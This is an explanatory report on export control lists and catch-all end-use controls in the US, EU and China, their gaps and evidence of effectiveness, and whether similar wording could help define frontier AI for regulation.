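# Catch-all export controls and "specially designed" clauses, and whether such language could help define frontier AI

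## What does a control list cover, and what does it miss?

Export controls are laws that forbid a company or a person to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without a government export licence (European texts say "authorisation"). They cover weapons, but most of the difficulty lies with dual-use items, such as machine tools, pumps, carbon fibre and computer chips, which have both civilian and weapons uses. In the United States, the State Department licenses munitions, and the Commerce Department licenses dual-use goods and some defence articles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021).

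Governments can't judge every shipment individually, so they publish control lists of the goods, software and technology that need an export licence. Exporters have to apply for a licence if their product matches an entry, but usually don't if it matches none. The practice took its modern shape early in the Cold War. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States and its main European allies set up a joint body in 1949 to agree on lists of embargoed items, and a committee under it coordinated restrictions on the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe.

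Four groups of supplier states now do most of the drafting.

- The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear material and equipment, and dual-use goods that could serve a nuclear weapons programme.
- The Australia Group, which dates from 1985, covers exports that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime, two years younger, covers missiles and uncrewed aircraft able to deliver weapons of mass destruction, and related dual-use items.
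- The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, covers conventional arms and related dual-use items.

These are informal groups that work by consensus, and many states outside them use their lists as a reference, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The lists bind exporters only once a government writes them into its own law. The European Union does so in Annex I to its dual-use regulation, and the European Commission (2025) amends the annex as the groups' decisions change. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) has a code beside each entry that comes from one of the groups, so a reader can trace a rule about capacitors, for example, to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

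### One machine, three tests

A frequency changer takes in electric current and puts out alternating current at a chosen frequency, which sets the speed of a motor. Industry also calls it a converter, an inverter or a drive. Pye (2015) notes in the trade article *EU targets high frequency drives* that high-frequency models have harmless uses, including in some medical diagnostic equipment.

They also run gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. A gas centrifuge is a thin-walled cylinder, between 75 and 650 mm across, that spins in a vacuum with its rim moving at 300 metres a second or more. The spin partly separates the lighter uranium isotope, which sustains a chain reaction, from the heavier one. Each machine separates very little, so a plant links many thousands of them, and their motors need current that alternates at a high, very steady frequency. The dimensions come from the Nuclear Suppliers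 Group's guidelines, which the International Atomic Energy Agency circulates as *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016).

Those guidelines contain the trigger list, so called because exporting anything on it triggers a demand for international safeguards, meaning inspection and accounting by the IAEA. One entry covers frequency changers "especially designed or prepared" to supply the motors of gas centrifuges. This is a design test, which depends on what somebody developed the item to do. The entry also requires an output of 600 Hz or more and frequency control better than 0.2%, so it covers a frequency changer only if it meets both the design test and these performance thresholds.

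Plenty of industrial drives could run a centrifuge although nobody designed them for one. A second entry deals with these. Its number in the British and European lists is 3A225, and it has no design condition. It covers any frequency changer usable as a motor drive that has

- a multiphase output of 40 volt-amperes or more (about the draw of an old light bulb),
- an operating frequency of 600 Hz or more, and
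- frequency control better than 0.2%.

This is a parameter test, which an item meets or fails on measurable values, regardless of what its maker intended or how it is labelled. According to a note in the UK government's text, the same device may be sold as a generator, electronic test equipment or an AC power supply.

Both entries give the same frequency and stability figures, but the wording about design can put two drives with identical data sheets under different rules. Under the IAEA text, suppliers of a trigger-list item are to obtain formal assurances from the recipient's government that exclude any nuclear explosive use, and to require a safeguards agreement from any state without nuclear weapons. The UK list also marks the equipment that includes the centrifuge drive, but not the ordinary industrial drive, as belonging to Annex IV of the EU regulation. The European Commission's *Report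 from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) describes that annex as the place for particularly sensitive items, which need a licence even between member states.

A drive that stops at 599 Hz matches neither entry, but the exporter may still need a licence if the buyer is an enrichment programme. Most modern systems add a catch-all control, which is a licence requirement for items that are on no list. Catch-alls rely on an end-use test, based on what the recipient will do with the item. According to a 2026 notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, the Belgian regions of Flanders and Wallonia require authorisation for unlisted dual-use items if the exporter has grounds for suspecting that they are or may be for one of the weapons uses named in the EU regulation. How much an exporter must know or suspect varies between legal systems. The drive maker KEB,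 in *Authorisation requirement according to goods list item 3A225 Annex I*, cautions customers that its advice covers only the list entry and that the purpose of use may create a separate requirement.

The three tests require different evidence. If an entry contains only numerical thresholds, an engineer can check the product's data sheet. A design test requires knowledge of the product's history, which may be in the developer's files or may not be recorded at all. An end-use test depends on what the buyer plans to do with the product, and a buyer planning a use that would trigger controls has a strong reason to hide it.

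### Why lists miss things

A control list that sets a threshold misses products just below it. When the EU tightened entry 3A225 in December 2014, an apparently minor change of wording brought many more drives within its scope, and manufacturers redesigned their products. Pye reported that Control Techniques had limited its newer range to 550 Hz from 2012 and revised older models to match, while Kollmorgen set the open-loop limit on its products at 599 Hz. *Dual Use*, a current manual from another manufacturer, Beckhoff, also puts the limit at 599 Hz, with a licence required from 600 Hz.

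The rule gave the firms a reason to do this, so it would be unfair to call it evasion, and if the cap holds, fewer capable drives circulate. But 600 Hz is not a physical threshold. With a simple two-pole motor, the rotor turns once for each cycle of the current. A rotor 160 mm across then needs about 600 Hz to reach a rim speed of 300 metres a second, whereas a rotor 650 mm across, the widest in the guidelines, would need only about 147 Hz. Building a rotor that wide is a serious engineering problem in itself, but the example shows that the frequency limit is an imperfect proxy for what the drafters worry about.

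Many of these caps are also set in software. A drive with hardware capable of 1,000 Hz and firmware that stops it at 599 Hz could be turned into the controlled version with one update. The UK government's text therefore exempts a performance-limited drive only if removing the limit requires returning it to the manufacturer or using special software, a code or a key. It also controls that software and those codes as separate items on the list. This approach works as long as the manufacturer keeps control of them.

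Substitutes are harder to deal with, because an entry describes one way of doing a job and a determined buyer can look for another. According to the IAEA text, several critical centrifuge components that do not rotate are neither difficult to make nor made of unusual materials, so a buyer hardly needs a specialist supplier for them. The text suggests watching quantities, since a plant needs so many of these components that the size of an order can indicate the end use. That is sensible advice, but order size is a feature of the transaction and can't be found by measuring a single part. Relabelling is a cruder way around a control. Under a note on metals and alloys in the UK list, exporters should not defeat the control by shipping raw or half-worked metal as supposedly finished products.

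Conversely, an item can match a control list's measurements without being meant for a weapons programme. In 2001 Iraq bought aluminium tubes, and the White House publicly cited them as evidence that the country was pursuing a nuclear weapon. Their 81 mm diameter was within the 75 to 650 mm range that the trigger list gives for centrifuge rotors. Pye recalls that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons programmes after the invasion, found no evidence of any effort to develop a centrifuge with an 81 mm aluminium rotor.

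A control list also misses technology that did not exist, or did not matter, when its drafters last met. The EU brings its list into line with the supplier groups roughly once a year; the European Commission's report records six updates between September 2021 and December 2025. The latest took effect on 20 November 2026, according to the customs software firm AEB in *Check your material master* (2026). It added chipmaking equipment and advanced integrated circuits, among other things, and reflects decisions the groups made in 2025, as The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported. In Europe, then, about a year passes between agreement and law, on top of the time the states take to agree.

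Every member of the Wassenaar Arrangement can veto additions to its control list, and Russia, a member, has blocked several since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. SIPRI notes that the EU and a growing number of states have responded by controlling the blocked items on their own authority. In May 2025, EU member states told the European Commission (2025) that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items, and the Commission added these to the EU's common list. The items are numbered in a separate "500" series, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *EU updates dual-use control list*. The British list also has a 500 series, and its entry for advanced computing chips, 3A501, has no supplier group's code beside it. This approach is quicker than waiting for consensus, but each state that uses it risks ending up with a slightly different list from its neighbours'.

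### What lists do well

Even so, governments have kept their lists, with good reason. A sales manager can check a list before signing a contract to see whether a product needs a licence. For Beckhoff's drive, the type code on the order is enough to tell. A common list also means that a company doesn't face a different rule in each country. The European Commission gave uniform public controls across all 27 member states as a reason for adding the blocked items to Annex I.

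Checking whether an item meets a listed threshold is also easy. The British entry for computing chips sets a threshold of 6,000 for "total processing performance", which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For the speed, the exporter uses the highest figure that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so nobody has to test the chip. A chip that performs 750 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores exactly 6,000. The UK government's notes give a second example, 300 trillion operations at 16 bits, but this scores only 4,800 by the same formula; the figure should be 375 trillion. Parameter tests make such mistakes easy to catch because anyone can redo the arithmetic.

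A control list that uses numerical limits can still be unclear. When entry 3A225 changed, Pye found drive makers unsure whether it applied only to drives on their own or also to machines with a drive inside. The prevailing opinion was that it covered both. An official can answer a narrow question like this once for everybody, but disputes about what a designer had in mind or what a buyer is planning have to be settled case by case.

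### From frequency changers to training compute

The same choice of tests faces anyone drafting a rule about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One idea is to let only a single international body, such as a consortium of states, develop these models. That rule would need a definition that developers could apply before starting work. Most existing legal definitions use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. Ten thousand chips that each perform 375 trillion operations a second would, at full speed for ninety days, perform about 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A limit in FLOP is a parameter test like the 600 Hz line. It is easy to state and check, but a developer can avoid it by stopping just short of the limit or finding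 a way to get the same ability from fewer operations. Export control lawyers met that problem decades ago and turned to design tests and end-use tests. Whether similar wording could serve as a backstop clause for AI, covering cases that fall outside the numerical definition, depends a good deal on how well it has worked where governments already use it.

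## How do catch-all controls work, and why were they added?

Catch-all controls are much newer than control lists. The first American ones date from the early 1980s, according to *"Catch All" Controls* (Nilsson, 2000), a talk by a senior Commerce Department analyst. During the 1970s, officials had realised that although the United States had one of the broadest export control systems in the world, it still couldn't stop buyers from making weapons of mass destruction with common goods that needed no licence. The new rule covered any item meant for nuclear use, from weapons to reactors and fuel, whatever its specifications.

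The nuclear rule did not cover chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles. Around the time of the 1991 Gulf War, US officials discovered that Iraq had been making all three with the help of low-level dual-use goods. In December 1990, President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which applied the nuclear rule's approach to these other weapons. The Commerce Department wrote it into its regulations the following year. Nilsson described the initiative's title as "our fancy name for 'catch all' controls".

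Catch-all controls also had a commercial purpose. As the Cold War ended, the US government stopped requiring licences for many goods. The Commerce Department processed 175,000 individual licences in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999. By Nilsson's figures, more than 95% of US exports were items on no control list. He presented catch-all controls as the way to keep that trade open without giving up on non-proliferation. The reasoning is sound up to a point, since licensing everything would delay an enormous number of harmless shipments, while a catch-all gives the government a legal basis for stopping the rare dangerous one. But officials see few of these shipments in advance, so the controls depend heavily on what exporters notice.

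Germany adopted a similar rule after a scandal of its own. In the late 1980s Libya built a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, south-west of Tripoli, that it presented as a pharmaceutical factory. A West German company, Imhausen-Chemie, had helped build it, and this publicly embarrassed the Bonn government in early 1989. Such a plant consists largely of vessels, pipes, valves and pumps that any chemical company might order, so a list of weapons equipment was of limited help. Over the next two years Germany tightened its export law and began requiring a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knew they were going to an arms project in certain countries.

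### From national rules to a UN resolution

A national catch-all has limited use inside a customs union, because goods can leave through whichever member state has the weakest rule. The European Union adopted a common catch-all in Regulation 3381/94 of 19 December 1994, its first regulation on dual-use exports. The catch-all was in Article 4 and covered items for use in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and the missiles to deliver them. A replacement regulation in 2000 added military uses in countries under an arms embargo. The EU rewrote the regulation again in 2009 and 2021, and the catch-all has stayed in Article 4.

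The supplier groups followed several years later. The Australia Group added a catch-all to its guidelines in June 2002, the Missile Technology Control Regime in September 2003 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2004. The Wassenaar Arrangement's version, from December 2003, covers unlisted items intended for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Its members agreed to require a licence once the government has informed the exporter of such a use. An exporter who is aware of such a use from another source must notify the government, which then decides whether to require a licence.

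On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state, including those outside the supplier groups, to keep weapons of mass destruction and related materials away from terrorists and other non-state actors. A few months earlier, the network through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sold centrifuge technology was exposed. Paragraph 3 requires effective national export controls, including "end-user controls". The resolution does not use the term "catch-all", and it defines related materials as those covered by treaties and supplier arrangements or included on national lists. A state could therefore argue that a control list and some checks on buyers are enough to comply. Most export control officials would probably consider that reading weak, but the text allows it.

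The resolution also affects US licensing decisions. When US officials review an application under the nuclear catch-all, one factor they consider is whether the recipient state has export controls, as described in paragraph 3, that are good enough to prevent the item from being passed on. This factor appears in *§ 744.2 Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

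### The American rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern dual-use exports from the United States. The regulations now rest on a 2018 act that has no expiry date. According to the Congressional Research Service, the previous act lapsed in 2001, and the system then ran on a presidential declaration of emergency.

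An exporter starts with five questions, set out in BIS's *Part 732*: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it and what else they do. The exporter uses the control list and a chart of countries to answer the first two. If the item and destination don't require a licence, the exporter still has to consider the recipient and the use.

The central legal provision is General Prohibition Five, one of ten general prohibitions in BIS's *Part 736*. Without a licence, nobody may "knowingly" send an item to an end user or end use that Part 744 of the regulations prohibits. The prohibition applies to any item subject to the EAR, listed or not. These items include goods leaving the United States, American goods already abroad, and foreign goods that contain more than a minimum share of controlled American content or are the direct product of certain American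 technology. Unlisted items are classified as EAR99. The regulations don't cover most published technology and software.

Part 744 then lists the uses that trigger the controls. The nuclear section covers work on nuclear explosives and their components, and work on reactors, fuel plants and similar facilities that are outside international safeguards. It also covers the most sensitive parts of the fuel cycle, such as separating isotopes or reprocessing spent fuel, with or without safeguards. An American maker of a 599 Hz drive would need a licence to knowingly sell it to an enrichment plant, even one the IAEA inspects. The section exempts 22 countries, including Japan, Germany and Turkey. It also generally excludes uranium mining and fusion reactors, according to *EAR Part 744*, a set of BIS training slides by Tongele, Johnson and colleagues.

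For missiles and drones, eCFR's *§ 744.3 Restrictions on certain rocket systems* bases its licence requirement on both the item's end use and the system's range. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the item will help to make or run a system with a range of at least 300 kilometres in one of 22 countries and territories, including China, Israel and Saudi Arabia. If the system is to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, the rule applies at any range and almost everywhere, with an exception for the nuclear forces of NATO's nuclear states. An exporter also needs a licence if it knows that an item is for a missile or drone in one of the 22 places but can't find out its range or whether it will carry such weapons. This is unusual, because ignorance normally helps the exporter under a rule based on knowledge. The drafters presumably added this requirement because suppliers of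 small parts are unlikely to learn the range of somebody else's missile.

The chemical and biological section has the widest geographical reach. BIS's *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* requires a licence for any item that the exporter knows will help to develop, make, stockpile or maintain such weapons anywhere in the world. The section also covers whole plants for making listed precursor chemicals, unless the plant is in an Australia Group country. No licence exception applies to this section or to missiles, and officials must refuse a licence if they judge that the export would make a "material contribution" to the weapons.

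Part 744 has grown well beyond weapons of mass destruction. An overview by BIS includes sections on cameras, ships' nuclear engines, microprocessors, military buyers and chipmaking. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the bureau added a control on advanced computing in certain data centres in November 2026. The newer sections vary in breadth, and "catch-all" describes some of them only loosely. The rule on military use covers every item under the EAR for Russia and Belarus, but for China it covers a set of low-level items on the control list that an exporter could otherwise often ship without a licence, such as certain machine tools, lasers and hydraulic fluids.

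A separate rule bars American citizens and companies from knowingly supporting nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons projects that the regulations cover, even by arranging a sale of foreign goods that never enter the United States. Transport, finance and employment can all count as support.

### What an exporter "knows"

The controls described so far depend on knowledge. If "knowledge" meant certainty, a buyer could defeat them by saying nothing, so BIS's *Part 772* defines the word more broadly. It covers positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur, and also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". The authorities may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them. The same definition applies where the regulations use "reason to know" or "reason to believe".

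The definition does not set a percentage for "high probability". An exporter who puts the chance of weapons use at one in five probably does not "know" of it in this sense, even though that is a serious risk if the item would complete a nerve agent plant. The definition also does not make careless exporters automatically liable, because it requires awareness. An honest company that missed a clue is in a different position from one whose managers saw the clue and chose not to discuss it. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, because both will say afterwards that they did not know.

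BIS tries to narrow the gap with guidance on "red flags", which are abnormal circumstances that suggest an inappropriate use, user or destination. For example, a buyer might be reluctant to discuss the end use, pay cash for an expensive item that would normally be financed, or turn down routine installation or training. The shipment might take a strange route or list a freight forwarder as its final destination. The order might also not fit the buyer's business. The standard example of this for at least 25 years has been a small bakery, which orders a high-performance computer in Nilsson's version and several sophisticated lasers in the current list.

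If there are no red flags, the exporter may rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to check it. If there is one, the exporter has to look into it and then reconsider everything it has learned. If the explanation holds up, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise, the exporter is advised to drop the transaction or submit the facts to BIS, for example in a licence application, and wait. A company that ships anyway risks having the authorities treat the unexplained flag as knowledge.

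The guidance also warns against "self-blinding". A company must not tell its sales staff to keep customers from mentioning the end use, and a policy of avoiding bad news would usually count against the company in an enforcement case. One employee's knowledge can count as the company's. This matters in a large firm, where a service engineer may have seen the customer's site while the person who signs the export papers has seen only an order form.

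According to its introduction, the guidance does not change the regulations. But it has grown from general clues about suspicious buyers to 29 numbered items, and most of the later ones deal with chipmaking and computing. Some are close to technical tests. For example, BIS treats a bridge or tunnel between a chip factory and a more advanced one as a sign that both do advanced work. An exporter can check for a bridge more easily than it can judge a buyer's intentions. But buyers can read the list too, and a procurement agent who has read it can avoid some of the warning signs by accepting the installation service and offering to pay by bank transfer.

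### The "is informed" notice

When the initiative first took effect, exporters complained that they did not know which buyers or projects worried the government. Much of that information was in intelligence files that exporters could not see. By Nilsson's account, the government responded by setting up a process for telling them. He described the process in 2000 as uncodified, but the power to inform exporters now appears in paragraph (b) of each of the current nuclear, missile and chemical-biological sections.

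Under that paragraph, BIS may inform a person that a particular export, or any export of specified items to a particular buyer, needs a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" of use in, or diversion to, a prohibited activity. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration may give a specific notice or direct someone else to give it. If the notice is oral, a signed letter must follow within two working days. If the goods are already on their way, the exporter may not go any further with the transaction without a licence.

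"Unacceptable risk" is a lower standard than knowledge, and a more sensible one for a government to apply, because officials can weigh how harmful the use would be as well as how likely it is. The one-in-five case above could therefore justify a notice. The notice itself triggers the licence requirement, whatever the exporter believes. Under the same paragraph, an exporter that knows of a prohibited use must apply for a licence even if it has received no notice.

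A private letter is quick and reveals little to the buyer, but it binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor without a letter may go on selling the same item in good faith. BIS can instead notify everyone by amending its regulations. The best-known example is the Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutes and people and specifies the licence requirement for each. A committee chaired by the Commerce Department, with members from Defense, State, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury, decides who goes on it. As Tongele and colleagues explain, the committee needs reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that a party is involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. These grounds cover much more than weapons of mass destruction.

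A listed company can evade a published list by buying through a firm with another name. BIS also lists 57 Chinese organisations as military buyers, but it warns that the list is not exhaustive and that exporters must still check buyers that are not on it. An exporter who finds no match therefore has useful information but can't treat it as clearance.

### Article 4 in the European Union

The European Union's current catch-all is Article 4 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021). It took effect on 9 September 2021 and also applies directly in Northern Ireland, according to the British notice to exporters *NTE 2021/12* (2021). A separate article covers unlisted cyber-surveillance equipment.

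Article 4 covers unlisted dual-use items for three kinds of use:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles capable of delivering them;
- a military end use in a country under an arms embargo, which includes equipment for making or testing military goods;
- parts for military goods that somebody exported from a member state without the necessary authorisation.

If the national authority informs the exporter that the items "are or may be intended" for such a use, the export needs an authorisation. This is the counterpart of the American notice. An exporter who is aware of such a use without having heard from the authority must notify it, and the authority then decides whether to require an authorisation. An American exporter with the same knowledge has to apply for a licence straight away.

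The European procedure lets the government review every case in which an exporter is aware of a covered use, and it spares the exporter from deciding whether the law requires a licence. But "aware" is a rather demanding standard. The American rules define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability and wilful avoidance of the facts, while the European regulation has no such definition of "aware". National courts and authorities may well read the word to include deliberate blindness, but this is not stated in Article 4.

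Under Article 4(3), member states can lower the threshold by requiring an authorisation when an exporter has "grounds for suspecting" a covered use. In the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), 16 of the 27 states report using this option, though Belgium does so only in Flanders and Wallonia. Germany, France and the Netherlands, three of the Union's largest exporters, do not use it. A company in Liège, in Wallonia, that has grounds for suspicion therefore needs an authorisation, while a competitor in nearby Aachen, Germany, with the same doubts about the same customer can ship without one unless the German authority learns of the order and steps in.

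More states are now listed as having adopted the option. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2022) listed eight, again including Belgium in part. Nine have joined the list since, and the Netherlands has left it. Some of this growth is probably due to better reporting. Italy appears as a "no" in 2022 and a "yes" in 2026, but the Italian decree that the later notice cites has been in force since February 2018.

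National law also varies on brokers, the intermediaries who arrange a sale between two other countries. Fifteen member states have used an option for unlisted items to extend their brokering controls. In some, such as Croatia and Austria, brokers need an authorisation only if the authority notifies them, whereas Ireland requires one whenever the items are or may be intended for a covered use. The Dutch rules, which still reflect the events that led to catch-all controls, require an authorisation to broker any of 37 chemicals to Iraq, whoever the buyer is.

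### China's broader grounds

China's Export Control Law took effect on 1 December 2020. Its catch-all, in Article 12, applies to goods, technology and services that are not on any control list. An exporter must apply for a licence if it knows, should know or has been notified by the authorities that an export may endanger national security and interests, be used in weapons of mass destruction or their means of delivery, or be used for terrorist purposes. Regulations on dual-use items, in force since 1 December 2024, repeat the rule and make the Ministry of Commerce responsible for administering it.

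"Should know" is easier for a government to prove than awareness. The test is what a competent exporter would have realised, so a company can fail it through carelessness. And because it is enough that the risk "may" exist, the exporter can't wait until a weapons use looks likely.

The words about national security and interests matter more. The other two grounds describe things a buyer might do, and an exporter can look for signs of them. Whether a sale harms China's interests may depend on a diplomatic dispute or a shortage at home, which the customer's paperwork won't reveal. For this ground, exporters probably have to rely mostly on notification by the ministry. The US Entity List also refers to national security and foreign policy interests, but exporters can see the names on it, whereas the Chinese law requires them to apply the broad wording themselves.

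China also has a public list of foreign buyers. In April 2025 it added 16 US entities to the list and prohibited dual-use exports to them, then suspended the measures. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 the ministry extended the suspension by two months to carry out an understanding from trade talks with Washington. During the suspension, exporters can apply for licences to supply these buyers. On the same day, BIS extended the suspension of one of its own rules until 10 January 2027. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) describes the rule, which would have applied end-user controls to affiliates of certain listed companies. Trade talks don't make a buyer less likely to divert a shipment, so a company that relies only on the lists is basing its checks partly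 on relations between the two governments.

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Exporter's knowledge, or a notice from BIS | Notice from the national authority; awareness triggers a duty to report; suspicion is enough in 16 states, one of them only in part | Exporter's actual or expected knowledge, or a notice from the authorities |
| **Mental state** | Certainty, near-certainty or awareness of a high probability | "Aware", or "grounds for suspecting" under the national option | "Knows or should know" that a risk may exist |
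| **End uses covered** | Nuclear, missile, chemical and biological; further military and computing uses in named countries | The same weapons; military use in embargoed countries; parts for illegally exported military goods | Weapons of mass destruction and their delivery; terrorism; harm to national security and interests |
| **Who decides that a licence is needed** | The exporter, unless BIS gives notice | The national authority; the exporter where the suspicion option applies | The exporter, unless the authorities give notice |

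### An odd order for a pump

Suppose four companies, in Ohio, Munich, Milan and Shanghai, make the same corrosion-resistant pump, which is on no control list. All four want to export it to a country outside the EU that is under no embargo. If the buyer is a fertiliser company that has ordered pumps for years and nothing about the order is strange, they can all ship without a licence.

Now a trading company that none of them has heard of orders twelve pumps, saying they are for water treatment. It wants a costly lining that resists strong acids, which clean water doesn't require. It declines installation and gives a freight forwarder as the final destination.

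For the company in Ohio, these are standard red flags. It doesn't need a licence yet, but it has to ask who will use the pumps and for what, and it shouldn't ship before it has a credible answer. Article 4 imposes no comparable duty on the Munich company, which is not aware of any weapons use. The Milan company has to consider whether it has grounds for suspecting one of the uses in Article 4. This is hard to judge, because the same oddities would fit a reseller hiding its customer from competitors, or a tax fraud. The Shanghai company has to consider what the authorities would later say it should have known, so it too would be wise to ask.

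The trading company replies that the pumps are for a pesticide institute. A quick search turns up press reports linking the institute's address to a chemical weapons programme, and the buyer refuses to supply a site plan. The Milan company now has grounds for suspicion, so it needs an authorisation. The Munich company probably still has no formal obligation, but it can refer the case to the German authority, which can then inform it that an authorisation is necessary. For the Ohio company, the red flags have become worse. It should drop the sale or take the facts to BIS, and if it ships, a prosecutor can argue that it was aware of a high probability of weapons use. The Shanghai company should apply for a licence, because the use "may" involve a weapon and an ordinary search would have revealed this.

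If someone at the institute then writes that the pumps are for a nerve agent line, the companies indisputably know the end use. The Ohio company needs a licence whatever the destination, and BIS must refuse the licence if the pumps would make a material contribution. The companies in Munich and Milan must notify their authorities, although the Milan company already needed an authorisation. The company in Shanghai must apply to the Ministry of Commerce.

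In other cases, a buyer with a good cover story places a normal order, and only an intelligence analyst has doubts. None of the four companies has done anything wrong or has any reason to hesitate, so only a government notice can stop the sale. All three legal systems provide for such a notice, and in the American system it works even if the pumps are already at sea.

The rules work less well when a company turns the order down. The Ohio company may decide that twelve pumps aren't worth the trouble, and under BIS's guidance, refusing the order is just as acceptable as submitting the facts. The Munich company's duty to notify applies to items that the exporter "proposes to export", so it arguably lapses once the company withdraws. Either company can then say nothing, while the buyer tries another pump maker, now knowing which questions to expect.

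## Do catch-all controls stop the transfers they aim at?

Nobody can tell directly whether catch-all controls stop the transfers they aim at, because the answer depends on sales that officials never heard about. The indirect evidence comes from government figures on licensing cases and from investigators who have taken weapons apart to see which foreign parts reached them. The licensing figures leave out sales that went unnoticed, while the recovered weapons provide no record of shipments that were blocked.

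### What governments count

Britain publishes some of the most detailed figures. Its *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) has separate rows for refusals that relied on a catch-all control. It also counts "Concerns" letters, which officials send when an exporter asks about a customer and they see a weapons or military risk. The letters recommend applying for a licence.

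| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals citing the catch-all for weapons of mass destruction | 77 | 33 | 34 |
| Refusals citing the catch-all for military end use | 447 | 296 | 194 |
| "Concerns" letters to exporters | 1,358 | 905 | 1,085 |

Catch-all controls are a routine part of licensing in Britain. Officials refused 508 individual licences in 2025. A refusal can cite both controls, so the first two rows represent between 194 and 228 of these refusals, or roughly two in five. That share is probably too low, because the government counts refusals under an older part of the military control in a different row, with arms embargoes. The advisory service handled 9,827 enquiries in 2025 and sent a letter in about one case in nine. Officials also stopped unlisted goods from leaving the country in 77 cases.

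The EU figures are less detailed. According to the European Commission, member states reported 487 refusals for 2024, worth €0.2 billion, against €77.6 billion of authorised trade. The refusal total does not separate listed goods from unlisted ones. The Commission's *Comprehensive data sets related to export controls of dual-use items* (2026) separates them for approvals. Fifteen states together issued 161 authorisations for unlisted items in 2024, compared with 18,549 ordinary individual export licences.

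The catch-all accounts for only a small part of the €3.2 billion that the EU report records for "other/non-listed" items, which make up 9% of the value of individual authorisations. About €2.9 billion consists of licences under national measures, which are mostly additional national control lists, while the 161 authorisations for unlisted items were worth only about €263 million. France and Spain account for nearly all of the €3.2 billion. The figures for unlisted items are uncertain because Spain and Luxembourg entered "not applicable", and Veronica Vella, a researcher at the University of Liège, cautioned that some data in an earlier edition were estimates because not every member state collects them.

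Refusals show that officials use the power and that it stops particular sales, at least for a time. They are very weak evidence of the share of dangerous sales stopped. Suppose a government correctly refuses 200 exports in a year under its catch-all. It would publish the same figure whether those were 90% of the dangerous orders, with about 22 getting through, or 10%, with 1,800 getting through.

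Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. British refusals under the military control more than halved in two years. Exporters may have learned not to apply in hopeless cases, suspect buyers may have moved to other suppliers, or officials may have missed more transfers of concern. The European Commission's *Report highlights EU's approach to export controls of dual-use items* (2025) presented a rise in refusals since 2021 alongside its conclusion that scrutiny had increased. Refusals then fell between 2023 and 2024, but that does not show that scrutiny had weakened.

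Criminal cases are too rare to establish whether catch-all controls stop the transfers they aim at. Britain recorded two export control convictions between 2021 and 2025, one over military training equipment for Qatar and the other over 4 kg of a sulphide compound for Pakistan. Both involved controlled goods, so neither tested a catch-all control.

### The parts in a North Korean rocket

North Korea launched its Unha-3 rocket in December 2012, and the South Korean navy recovered debris from the sea. The UN's Panel of Experts on North Korea, which monitored the sanctions, studied the debris and identified 14 types of component from foreign companies, according to King's College London. The British components were two temperature transmitters sold in 2011, five pressure transmitters sold in 2006 and 2010, and a resistor that the panel could not trace. Other parts came from the United States,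 South Korea, Switzerland and China, and some from old Soviet Scud missiles.

At most two of the 14 types were on the UN's lists of banned items. NK News' *Parts from U.S., UK and SK in North Korean rocket* mentions one possible breach, and The Herald's *DPRK used US, UK components on rocket* mentions two. Some ball bearings met all four listed criteria (tolerance, inner diameter, outer diameter and width), but the panel could not date them and thought they might be Soviet bearings from the 1980s. The other candidates were electrical connectors that are "now prohibited". That wording suggests they were banned after the purchase, which may explain why the counts differ.

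For the other twelve or more types, a catch-all was the only control likely to apply, unless a national list went further than the UN's. It did not stop the parts that ended up in the rocket, but the debris doesn't prove that any seller had grounds for suspicion. Factories worldwide use pressure transmitters, and we can't tell from the date of a manufacturer's sale who resold the part or when it reached North Korea. We also can't tell from the debris how many other purchases failed, or how much time and money the successful ones took.

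It is also unclear how much the foreign parts mattered. The Herald reported that some experts thought North Korea might have been able to make the cheap components itself and had bought them because it was short of money. If so, even a perfect control on those parts would have made the rocket more expensive but would not have prevented its launch.

In March 2013, three months after the launch, the Security Council adopted a catch-all in Resolution 2094, which called on states to block any item they judged could contribute to North Korea's nuclear or missile programmes. A year later, the UN's *Report of the Panel of Experts on North Korea* (2014) concluded that no new measures were needed to slow those programmes further. States already had ample legal power to stop such sales and needed to use it.

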